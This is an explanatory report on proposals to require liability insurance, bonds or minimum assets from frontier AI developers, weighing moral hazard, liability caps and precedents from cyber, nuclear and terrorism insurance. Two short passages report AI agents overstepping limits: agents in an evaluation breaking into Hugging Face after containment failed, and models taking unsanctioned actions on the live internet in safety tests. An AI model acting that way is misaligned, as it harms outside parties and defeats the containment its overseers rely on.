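# Critiques of Mandatory Insurance and Bonding for AI Developers

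## What an insurance or bonding requirement is and why it is proposed

A financial responsibility requirement is a legal duty for a person or company to show, before acting, that they can pay for harm they may cause. Car owners in nearly every US state meet this duty by carrying liability insurance, and building contractors and nuclear operators have similar duties. Some scholars and politicians want to extend the duty to companies that develop artificial intelligence, especially "frontier" developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

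The proposals are meant to ensure that there is money to compensate victims if an AI system causes harm, and to help prevent that harm. An insurer that will have to pay for accidents has a reason to charge careless firms more, inspect them, and refuse to cover those that will not improve. Scholars call this use of premiums, conditions and inspections "regulation by insurance", and most of the dispute is about whether it works.

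### How a developer comes to owe damages

Liability insurance pays only what an insured developer legally owes. Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, the injured person must prove that the developer took less care than a reasonable firm would have and that this caused the harm. A developer that followed good industry practice and still released a harmful model may owe nothing.

Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that the activity caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts have long applied this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would apply it to frontier developers when an AI model causes, for example, 100 or more deaths or over $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. The bill does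 not require developers to carry insurance, so it would not ensure that a liable developer could pay.

The AI LEAD Act, a federal product liability bill, would expose developers to claims for defective design and failure to warn, as well as to strict liability, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A business that merely deploys the system could ask to be dismissed from the case, but only if the developer is available and solvent.

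Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents show whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) does damage. Eastland also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new AI rules. That approach relies heavily on lawsuits, which can recover only as much as the defendant can pay.

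### Insurance, bonds and the judgment-proof problem

Under a liability insurance contract, the developer pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay damages the developer owes, up to a policy limit. The developer remains liable for damages above the limit, anything the policy excludes, and usually a deductible, which is the first part of each loss. The insurer permanently bears the rest.

With a cash bond, the developer sets aside its own money, which victims or the state can draw on if the developer fails to pay. Any loss comes out of the developer's own funds, but it cannot use that money for other purposes while the bond is in place. A surety bond avoids tying up the cash because a third party, the surety, guarantees payment in return for a fee. The surety resembles a lender more than an insurer, because after paying the victim it can demand the money back from the developer. It takes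 a lasting loss only if the developer cannot repay.

A minimum-asset rule is looser than any of these. It requires the firm to own assets worth at least a given sum, but nobody holds those assets for future victims, and a firm in decline can use them up before a court rules.

All four devices respond to what economists call the judgment-proof problem, which arises when a firm cannot pay a court award in full. A developer that expects to pay for whatever harm it causes will weigh the cost of delaying a release for more safety testing against all the harm the delay might prevent. But a company can lose no more than it owns, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A disaster many times worse than one that just bankrupts the company therefore costs the owners no more, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no reason to prevent the additional harm, which the victims bear. The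 problem arises with smaller disasters for a start-up than for a company with the assets of Google or Microsoft, but a large enough disaster would exhaust those assets too.

A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy adequate insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses to other people that the firm could otherwise avoid paying for through bankruptcy. Gabriel Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this is why the market will not provide coverage for the largest harms on its own, and why coverage has to be mandatory.

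Customers can protect themselves to some extent by contract or by taking their business elsewhere, but outsiders cannot. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weil attributes the breach to weakened safeguards and failed containment. Hugging Face was not using the agents, so it had no contract for their use in which it could have required precautions or settled who would pay.

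### Weil's proposal: insurers in place of hired auditors

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote in reply to a rival plan in which the government licenses private "independent verification organizations" to assess whether developers manage their risks well. The plan's supporters include Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted legislation for it. Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities shopped among credit-rating agencies for favorable ratings, and Weil expects AI developers to do the same with verifiers.

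Weil's proposal starts with compulsory liability insurance. The government would set minimum coverage for developers in different circumstances and check that insurers are solvent and deal fairly. It would not need to judge which models are safe. Weil does not give a dollar figure for the minimum.

The insurer then takes over the auditor's work. It could employ the same specialists that a verification body would, or hire an independent evaluator, but either way the evaluator would answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong. Insurers would base premiums on what they can observe before any loss: the computing power used in training, the results of safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys the model. They would charge more where those left the risk unclear, which Weil likens to "a tax on opacity and misalignment". Each policy would cover the developer as a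 whole for one year. The insurer would have to reassess the risk if the developer undertook a new frontier training run or decided to publish a model's parameters.

Under Weil's plan, a developer that buys insurance would stay legally liable and pay part of each loss itself. Weil considers this cost-sharing essential because a fully insured firm has less reason to be careful (moral hazard). California's SB 813, a failed bill, would instead have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards. Such a shield gives developers a reason to meet the standards but little reason to exceed them.

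The plan's reach ends where insurers' capital does. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and accepts that no private pool of capital could cover an AI catastrophe on that scale. Faced with such a loss the insurer would itself be judgment-proof, and the premium would not reflect the danger. For these harms Weil turns to other tools:

- a duty on insurers to disclose their risk assessments, with liability for false ones, and public oversight of the risks that premiums miss;
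- shared liability, under which every frontier developer pays part of the bill for a catastrophe that one of them causes;
- a government backstop, meaning a promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover;
- punitive damages after near misses, set high enough to reflect the disaster that nearly happened.

Weil also argues that the precautions which prevent ordinary losses, such as tighter security and closer monitoring of agents, largely prevent catastrophes too. If so, pricing the smaller risks well would also reduce the larger ones. This is plausible for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which is Weil's example, but less obvious for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, where an insurer might learn very little from a long run of small claims.

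### Trout's two mandates

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) focuses the requirement on catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so benefits from demand for it, though Trout states that the company did not fund the research. Both critics and supporters can use the paper, because it describes in some detail a mandate that would fail.

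That mandate is broad and shallow. It requires many developers, and many businesses that use their models, to insure against a wide range of harms, most of them small and frequent. Policy limits are around $100 million, and insurers may add exclusions. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business. Some would underprice to win market share and collect claims data, and most would wait for losses before studying the risk closely. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest AI companies would buy their policies from captives, which are insurance companies they own. Trout concludes that such a law would do little, if anything, to increase welfare.

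Trout favours a mandate that would apply to a few frontier developers and cover only specified catastrophic risks, with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would need a high rating for financial strength, and captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure, would not qualify.

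The bar on captives follows from Trout's view that judgment-proofness is only one of several reasons why AI developers take too little care. Others are the race for market share, the overconfidence of founders, and the fact that a firm that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. A captive of a very rich company may be well able to pay claims, but it does what its parent wants, so it would correct none of these other problems.

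Insurers willing to sell this cover would be hard to find. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few might offer limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of roughly 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but that the market would probably fail well above $500 million. Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and threaten to make existing insurers pool the risk if the developers don't. Both arrangements have precedents in nuclear power. The better mandate therefore depends on a second intervention to create the insurer, and Trout concedes that halting AI development because insurance was unavailable would be a hollow victory.

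Weil's and Trout's proposals are more alike than their different emphases suggest. Trout's $2 billion is one eight-thousandth of the COVID-19 estimate that Weil uses for scale, so even Trout's high coverage requirement would leave most of an extreme loss uncovered. They differ mainly over what the insurer should study. Weil would have it price reasonably likely harms and hopes the benefits extend to larger ones, while Trout would have it study only catastrophes.

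### Other calls, and the law as it stands

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also called for compulsory liability insurance for AI developers. The European Parliament had already asked the European Commission in October 2020 to propose a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. The Commission's 2022 draft AI Liability Directive mainly eased the victim's burden of proof and left compulsory insurance to a later review. The Commission withdrew the draft in 2025.

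As of December 5, 2026, no law in force appears to require AI developers, as such, to carry liability insurance or post a bond. Some narrower requirements exist. California, for example, requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to show $5 million in insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance, but this rule does not cover developers of general-purpose models. The main state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois, rely mainly on disclosure instead. Of these, only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

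The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the largest developers retain licensed verifiers, but it contains no duty to insure, post a bond or hold minimum assets. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in September. Weil suggests that an amendment could tie its verifiers to insurance. Section 5 currently makes licensed verifiers immune from suit over the catastrophic risks they assess, except for willful misconduct. The amendment would have to reverse that immunity, because Weil's whole case is that verifiers should pay for their mistakes.

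The bill might also limit what states could do. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. Insurance is not on that list, so a state could perhaps still require proof of cover. But a law that required insurers to inspect a developer's safety practices might count as third-party auditing.

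Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026. Its announced purpose, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, is to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Easier lawsuits would increase what developers owe but would not by themselves guarantee that developers can pay.

Critics raise five main objections to mandatory insurance and bonding. They argue that insurance can reduce the incentive to take care, that insurers lack the loss data to price AI risk, and that the liability caps which may accompany a mandate weaken deterrence. They also argue that the requirement may favour large firms and that it is poorly suited to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

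## Economic theory: moral hazard, liability caps and the cost of bonds

According to much of the economic literature, insurance reduces caution by creating moral hazard, so the idea of using it to make AI developers safer needs some defending. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) offer a general defence in *Outsourcing Regulation*, arguing that private insurers can outperform government in creating incentives for safe behaviour.

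In a shortened version that the libertarian Cato Institute published, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue base their case for insurers on information and incentives. An insurer must estimate its customers' likely losses to set a price, and the same data help show which precautions work. Once it has collected the premium, it keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss it prevents. Government regulators earn nothing extra for good results and often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate, while courts know only what the parties tell them. The professors also think premiums are more flexible than rules, because a discount lets each firm decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, while a rule requires every firm to adopt it.

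Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers seldom live up to the hope that they will make policyholders safer. According to Trout's review of the debate, such skeptics say that insurers fail to coordinate, underprice risk to gain market share, or coach policyholders through box-checking exercises. Both sides accept that insurers do some useful safety work, and much of their disagreement is about what to compare it with. If insurance makes a firm less careful and the insurer's inspections restore only half of the lost care, the public is still worse off than if the firm had no insurance.

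Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. Insurance can only make a firm less careful if the firm already takes the right amount of care, so the room for improvement depends on how careless the firm would be without it. Trout sees little room where the victims are customers, who can often avoid an unsafe product, and much more where a rare catastrophe would hit outsiders. This gives lawmakers two effects to compare, but Trout does not try to estimate the size of either.

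### Why each of the insurers' tools can fail

*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) identifies seven kinds of regulatory activity by liability insurers, from pricing to research. Insurers act most directly on a developer through deductibles, risk-based premiums, inspections, policy conditions and refusal to insure.

According to Trout, Abraham and Schwarcz regard a deductible as an absence of insurance, not something the insurer achieves. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size. This disagreement hardly matters for the largest harms, because a developer bankrupted by a disaster loses all its assets with or without a deductible.

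Risk-based premiums reward care only if the insurer can see it. Insurers often judge a customer by its past claims, but a developer with a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster will probably go decades without one, whether or not it is careful. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price differences in risk between AI companies' technologies, and expects them to rely on cruder measures such as the scale of a company's operations. Such a premium rises when the company deploys its models more widely, so it may restrain reckless expansion, but it gives the company no discount for testing them more thoroughly.

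Inspection could fill that gap, but Logue (2015), who co-wrote the case for insurers, concedes in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* that insurers do surprisingly little of it. Logue suggests that tort law may be partly to blame, because in most American states an insurer that carries out a safety inspection carelessly risks being liable to the people who get hurt.

Insurers can also make cover conditional on precautions, and refuse a claim if the policyholder broke the terms. Cyber insurers, for example, may insist on multi-factor authentication. But a fixed list of precautions can go out of date quickly in AI, and refusing a claim hurts the victim as well as the policyholder. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, therefore suggest that victims might claim directly from the insurer, which could not use a breach of the policy against them. European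 motor insurance already works this way. The insurer would have to pay the victim, then try to recover the money from a developer that might already be bankrupt.

An insurer's bluntest tool is refusing to sell cover. Under a strict insurance mandate, a model that no insurer would cover could not operate. In Faure and Li's view, this would make insurers the de facto licensors of AI. But one insurer's refusal achieves little if a competitor will sell cover.

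Competition weakens prevention in another way. If an insurer pays to study a developer and makes it safer, a rival that spent nothing can then offer that developer a lower premium. Trout takes this point from Abraham and Schwarcz. The problem is worse under the one-year policies that Weil proposes, because the developer can switch insurers every year. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that competition encourages prevention, because an insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can require it, cut its price and win business. That seems right for precautions that pay off within the policy year, but it is less convincing for safety research, where the costs come first and competitors can copy the results. AI developers probably need a lot of research before anyone knows which precautions work.

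A single insurer for the whole industry would keep more of the benefit of safety research, which is one reason Trout favours a mutual. But under negligence law, even that insurer may lose by raising the industry's standard, though it gains by bringing lagging firms up to the existing one. Courts in practice compare a firm with the best practices of its industry, so research that improves those practices also raises what every policyholder might owe.

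A liability insurer can also cut its losses without preventing any harm, for instance by hiring lawyers who hide damaging information. Trout considers this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and prefers strict liability partly because it gives lawyers less to argue about. Avraham and Porat, in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, suggest that insurers might even preserve risks, because without risk they would have no business. Other scholars dispute this. A mandate should also weaken the motive, because developers would have to buy cover however safe they became.

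### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and extra care costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. On average the care would prevent $500 million of harm a year (half a percent of $100 billion), so the developer ought to take it. But the developer has only $10 billion in assets, which is the most a disaster could cost it. The care is therefore worth only $50 million a year to its owners, who will not spend $200 million on it.

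If the law requires a $2 billion policy, the disaster would still bankrupt the developer, which would owe the other $98 billion, so the $50 million incentive remains. If the insurer can observe the developer's care and charges a fair price, care cuts the yearly premium from $20 million to $10 million and raises the developer's total gain to $60 million. If the insurer cannot observe it, the gain stays at $50 million. Both figures are far below the $200 million that care costs. For care to pay, the developer would need at least $30 billion of cover from an insurer that observes care and prices it. The premium would then fall by $150 million, which, added to the original $50 million, just matches the cost. Trout puts the upper limit of what commercial insurers can cover at about $20 billion.

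The same $2 billion policy can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent smaller accidents. An uninsured developer would pay for a $1 billion accident itself, so halving a 1 percent annual chance of one is worth $5 million a year to it. The policy covers the whole loss and removes that incentive, unless the insurer charges more careful developers less or leaves the developer a share of the loss. This supports Trout's idea of limiting a mandate to catastrophes, but it also suggests that the proposed $2 billion minimum is too low for the premium alone to change a developer's behaviour.

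If a statute capped the developer's liability at $2 billion and the developer insured all of it, it would no longer have to pay for a disaster out of its own assets. Taking care would save it $10 million a year in premiums if the insurer charged careful developers less, and nothing otherwise.

A $2 billion cash bond shifts no loss to anyone else, so it creates no moral hazard and the incentive stays at $50 million. If, for illustration, tying up the money costs 6 percent a year after any interest the bond earns, the developer pays $120 million a year.

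| Arrangement | Yearly gain from care if the insurer prices it | Yearly gain if the insurer does not |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million (no insurer) | $50 million (no insurer) |
| $2 billion policy | $60 million | $50 million |
| $30 billion policy | $200 million | $50 million |
| $2 billion statutory cap, fully insured | $10 million | $0 |
| $2 billion cash bond | $50 million (no insurer) | $50 million (no insurer) |

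The bond looks very expensive beside a fair premium of $10 million to $20 million, but real premiums may be much higher. Insurers mentioned premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit to Trout, for much smaller policies. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, at least as much as the bond.

The table also leaves out the insurer's power to require care as a condition of cover. A monopoly insurer could make the developer choose between spending the $200 million and stopping operations. Competing insurers probably could not, because the care saves an insurer only $10 million a year in expected claims. A rival could drop the requirement, charge $10 million more, and offer the developer a much better deal.

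### Insurance against minimum assets

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses the choice more generally. Let *x* be what a party spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the party's assets. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. A party whose assets are smaller than the harm minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, and so takes too little care.

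A minimum-asset rule keeps the poorest parties out of the activity but does not make those who remain more careful. Compulsory insurance makes parties more careful if insurers can observe care. A party whose cover and assets must together equal *z* minimises *x + p(x)z*, where *x* is its spending on care and *p(x)* is the probability of an accident. Care therefore rises with the requirement and reaches the right amount when *z* equals the harm, *h*. Shavell proves that, under these conditions, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement.

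If insurers cannot observe how much care policyholders take, insured policyholders take less. Besides this ordinary moral hazard, Shavell describes a "premium-related" kind, in which paying the premium leaves the policyholder with less to lose and so less reason to take care. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $1 million claim would lose everything, with or without $500,000 of cover. But after paying a $30,000 premium, that person has only $170,000 left to lose. The worked example ignores this effect because a $120 million premium would reduce the developer's $50 million incentive by only $0.6 million.

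Shavell uses two sets of numbers to show that the better requirement depends on the case. In one, care makes no difference and each participant has a 10 percent chance of causing a harm of 100, an expected harm of 10. A third of the population would gain 15 from the activity and should take part, while the rest would gain 5 and should not. The minimum asset requirement must be 50 to keep out the low-gain group, but this also excludes high-gain people with less than that. Compulsory insurance for the full harm is better here because it costs each participant 10, which deters the low-gain group and admits any high-gain person who can afford the premium.

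In the other case, care costing 2.49 cuts the chance of the same harm from 15 to 10 percent. A person with assets of 50 takes care because doing so saves an expected 2.5. Even a small premium is enough to make that person stop taking care, so the asset rule works better. Shavell chose such closely matched figures to prove that this outcome is possible, and they do not show how common it is.

For AI, then, much depends on whether the bigger problem is developers doing too much or doing it carelessly. If insurers can see how widely a company deploys its models but not how well it tests them, insurance may reduce excessive deployment but make carelessness worse. Shavell assumes that care affects the chance of an accident. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* finds that when care affects the size of the harm instead, the best policy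 may be to ban judgment-proof parties altogether. AI developers can take both kinds of care, by testing models before release to make an accident less likely and by shutting them down quickly to limit the damage.

Shavell models individuals and warns that the results change for firms. The analysis mostly still applies when a firm's victims are outsiders, but when they are its own customers, these requirements tend to do more harm than good, because customers who understand the risk already pay less for a dangerous product.

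### Faure and Li's conditions

Faure and Li accept compulsory insurance only where an activity could cause serious damage and the responsible party might be unable to pay. They criticise the European Parliament's 2020 resolution for requiring it for all "high-risk" AI. Recruitment software, for example, counts as high-risk under the proposed EU AI Act because it can violate people's dignity, but it is unlikely to bankrupt its operator.

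They add that enough cover must be available before the duty to insure begins, and that the law should accept alternatives such as bonds, bank guarantees, self-insurance and risk-sharing pools. They also argue that the duty should fall on one party that controls the activity, because making everyone in the supply chain insure the same risk wastes money.

Frontier developers plausibly meet the insolvency condition for catastrophes, but the availability condition is much harder to meet at $2 billion, where Trout expects the private market to fail. Trout would also exclude captives, while Faure and Li would allow captives that are adequately funded. Lawmakers have good reason to side with Faure and Li if they mainly want victims to get paid, and with Trout if they want outside pressure on developers.

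### Policy limits, statutory caps and contractual caps

Critics of "capped" liability may mean any of three limits. A policy limit restricts only what the insurer pays. A statutory cap restricts what the developer owes to anyone. A contractual cap restricts what the developer owes to a customer who agreed to it. Software vendors often limit their liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, so a customer paying $1 million a year could recover at most $1 million of a $50 million loss. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would give developers and users wide freedom to divide liability by contract, but not for harm to third parties, who have no contract to negotiate.

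Trout, an independent researcher, proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that AI developers' liability should be strict, exclusive and capped by statute, as it is in nuclear power. This would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer. This reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to the developer's policy, because they do not face claims from several policyholders over one event. Trout thinks developers should be the ones liable because users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. The cap is meant to keep premiums affordable.

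One objection to a liability cap is that it removes any reason to prevent harm above the cap. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a cap well above the developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them reduce their activity.

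The reply works for a very high cap, because a developer with $10 billion has nothing extra to lose when its liability goes from $200 billion to unlimited. But the promised improvement depends on far more insurance than the $20 billion or so that Trout, in a later article, considers commercially available, and legislators might well lower the cap to what insurers will sell. In the worked example, if the developer has $20 billion of cover and its premium reflects how much care it takes, care is worth $150 million a year to it under unlimited liability, but only $100 million if the law also caps liability at $20 billion. If the insurer cannot price care, care is worth $50 million a year without the cap and nothing with it. It is also not necessarily bad for developers to do less, since Trout argues in the later article that competition may already be pushing AI companies to deploy too fast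 and too widely.

Faure and Li's simpler solution is to limit the amount that developers must insure but leave their liability unlimited. The policy limit already protects the insurer, so a statutory cap on liability at the same level seems to protect only the developer's own assets.

Weil and Arnold point out that premiums will not track risk, even where insurance is compulsory, if gaps in the law, safe harbors, federal preemption or weak enforcement let developers avoid paying for harm. An insurer that expects no successful claims has no reason to charge a dangerous developer more than a safe one.

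### Harm too large to insure

The worked example shows how Weil's punitive damages for near misses could work. The developer cannot pay $90 billion of the $100 billion harm. Suppose that near misses happen 20 times as often as disasters, and that the same care halves the frequency of both. A penalty of $4.5 billion for each near miss would add as much to the developer's expected costs as the unpaid $90 billion, in amounts it could afford. Care would then save the developer $450 million a year in expected penalties on top of the original $50 million, for a total equal to the $500 million benefit to society. However, courts would have to know how close each incident came to disaster, and developers facing such penalties would have a powerful reason to hide incidents.

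If frontier developers shared liability, as Weil also suggests and as nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act, victims could collect $50 billion from five developers worth $10 billion each, instead of $10 billion from one. If the rivals pay only what the responsible developer cannot, that developer still gains $50 million from taking care, while its four rivals together gain $200 million. Taking care is now worth more to the industry than it costs, but the developer will do so only if its rivals can monitor it and either pay it or force it to act.

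A government backstop would compensate victims without giving developers a new reason to be careful. Trout suggests that a well-designed one could work like a tax on uninsurable risks. The government would then have to judge how dangerous each developer is and charge it accordingly. Weil's plan would leave that judgement to insurers.

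## The record of insurance and bonding in other industries

Some critics doubt that insurers can judge how dangerous a developer is, and their first example is cyber insurance. Insurers have tried for more than two decades to judge how well companies protect their computers, and these critics think the insurers have mostly failed.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for damage and lawsuits from hacking, data leaks and similar incidents. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s and covered little, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS is a Washington think tank, and Fathom, which promotes licensed private verifiers, sponsored the study. The market grew after 2002, when California passed the first US law requiring companies to disclose leaks of personal data. People who learned of a leak could sue, and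 companies bought insurance against the lawsuits.

By 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security wanted a bigger cyber insurance market because it expected insurers to improve security. It thought they would learn from claims which precautions worked, give discounts for them, and update their requirements at each yearly renewal. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the market grew but did little for security. Schwarcz co-wrote the 2022 critique of insurers, and Wolff studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University.

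Cyber insurers lacked data from the start. Companies had to report leaks of personal data but not espionage or ransomware (attacks that lock a firm's files until it pays), and most kept those attacks quiet to protect their reputations. The data insurers did get went out of date as attackers changed tactics. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

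Cyber insurers have also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most rely on long questionnaires, which miss technical details. A company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, for example, while some of its old accounts still lack it. A closer inspection costs money and annoys customers, who can go to a rival insurer. In a companion piece, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers therefore set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a firm that improves its security often saves nothing.

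In cyber insurance, the lawyers an insurer supplies after an attack sometimes keep findings out of the record because plaintiffs could use them in court. This has made it harder to learn from incidents, since the insurer then cannot tell from its own claims which safeguards the customer had in place. Trout fears this kind of concealment most.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. Companies have no legal duty to report many kinds of AI incident, and the victim of a cyberattack may never find out that AI wrote the malicious code. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to give insurers good data. Their objection is therefore much stronger for general-purpose models than for AI as a whole.

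Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report AI incidents and test their systems, rather than wait for insurers to gather the data. Congress did not pass a broad reporting law for cyber incidents until 2022, twenty years after California passed its data breach law, and they think an earlier federal law would have made cyber insurance stronger too. They admit that regulators will also find it hard to know which safeguards to require. Incident reporting does not provide money for victims, so it can replace only the preventive part of an insurance mandate.

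Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurance has stayed profitable. The usual measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, which insurers typically aim to keep between 40 and 60 percent. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers about $3 billion, but the loss ratio for American cyber insurance that year was only 32.4 percent. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to employees working from home on poorly protected systems during the pandemic. Trout reports that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels.

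The pandemic probably explains only part of the surge, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the rise in ransomware claims to 2019, before the lockdowns. More importantly, the profits show that insurers charged enough overall, which they could do without making any customer safer. Trout accepts that the figures are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual customers, and that exclusions and low limits on catastrophe coverage helped keep the business profitable.

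Trout's better evidence is that insurers have changed their methods. Some now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses, and insurers have largely agreed to require certain security controls. For AI, they could use red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to see how it fails. This is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant and can produce figures before anyone suffers a loss. For instance, CSIS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found OpenAI and Anthropic models taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. An insurer would still have to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use and what it would cost.

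As Trout argues, even crude premiums might lead developers to deploy their models less widely, but only if the premiums are large compared with what the extra deployment earns. Revenue-based premiums for cyber insurance, for example, probably haven't led many companies to use fewer computers.

CSIS argues that cyber insurance went wrong because insurers never had the tools to see inside their customers' systems. It recommends that governments license independent verifiers to inspect AI systems, a policy its sponsor also wants. Cyber insurers' use of continuous scanning suggests that insurers can develop such tools themselves, but doing so took them about twenty years.

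### Pricing disasters that rarely happen

Nuclear power is the nearest precedent for insuring against catastrophes, which produce very few claims, unlike cyberattacks. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their capital in a single body, American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the coverage.

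Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with money from the industry. If an accident happened today, the operator's own policy would pay first. If that ran out, every reactor operator in the country would have to contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The Act caps liability at the total of these two layers, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any remaining harm. The insurers therefore cover only the first layer. Trout notes that, after inflation, the most they will cover has barely risen since 1957.

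Within those limits, the insurers seem to have judged the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident (damage to a reactor's core) in about 400 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. A government-commissioned report had put the figure at one in 20,000 in 1975. In a country with 100 reactors, that would be an accident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked the record of actual accidents in 1992, and according to Trout, the insurers' estimate had been closer.

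This comparison may overstate how well the insurers forecast the risk. A reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, after the government's report but before the study of premiums. The insurers may therefore have had the benefit of hindsight, although Trout dates their accuracy to the 1970s. Insurers also tend to charge extra when a risk is uncertain, and a premium that was high for that reason could look like a good forecast. Still, the price they set with very little loss data implied a far more realistic risk than the official estimate did.

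American Nuclear Insurers inspects each nuclear plant it covers and can add a surcharge to the plant's premium. Its ratings of the plants correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with an industry safety index. This is good evidence that insurers can set premiums according to how careful their customers are, even without a long history of claims. But American Nuclear Insurers is a pool with no competitors for this cover, so no rival can undercut it by skipping inspections.

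The nuclear industry's mutual insurer adds further pressure by requiring its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout reports that when one utility's managers ignored warnings, the institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. The threat of federal regulation backed the institute, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's improved safety record is due to insurance.

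Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included it in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Lenders often insist on terrorism insurance, so major construction projects stalled. In 2002 Congress created a federal backstop, which pays part of insurers' losses from a very large attack.

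Trout attributes the difference between the nuclear and terrorism records to whether insurers had recognised the risk. On this account, insurers price a known danger competently, even when they are very unsure how likely it is, but fail badly with one they have not considered. COVID-19 fits this pattern. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Some of them thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

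Sorting risks this way is easier after a disaster than before one. Terrorist attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, yet American insurers still covered terrorism at no extra charge. They knew that attacks happened but had apparently not worked out how bad one could get. Insurers today may not have worked out what a biological attack would cost them either, even though many people have warned that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

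Trout suggests using scenario exercises, which the federal terrorism insurance program already requires, to make insurers recognise catastrophic risks. But an insurer that recognises such a risk may exclude it from coverage, as many did with terrorism after 2001, unless the law forbids this. Trout's mandate would forbid it. Insurers' good record on recognised risks also comes largely from policies whose limits protected them from the worst losses.

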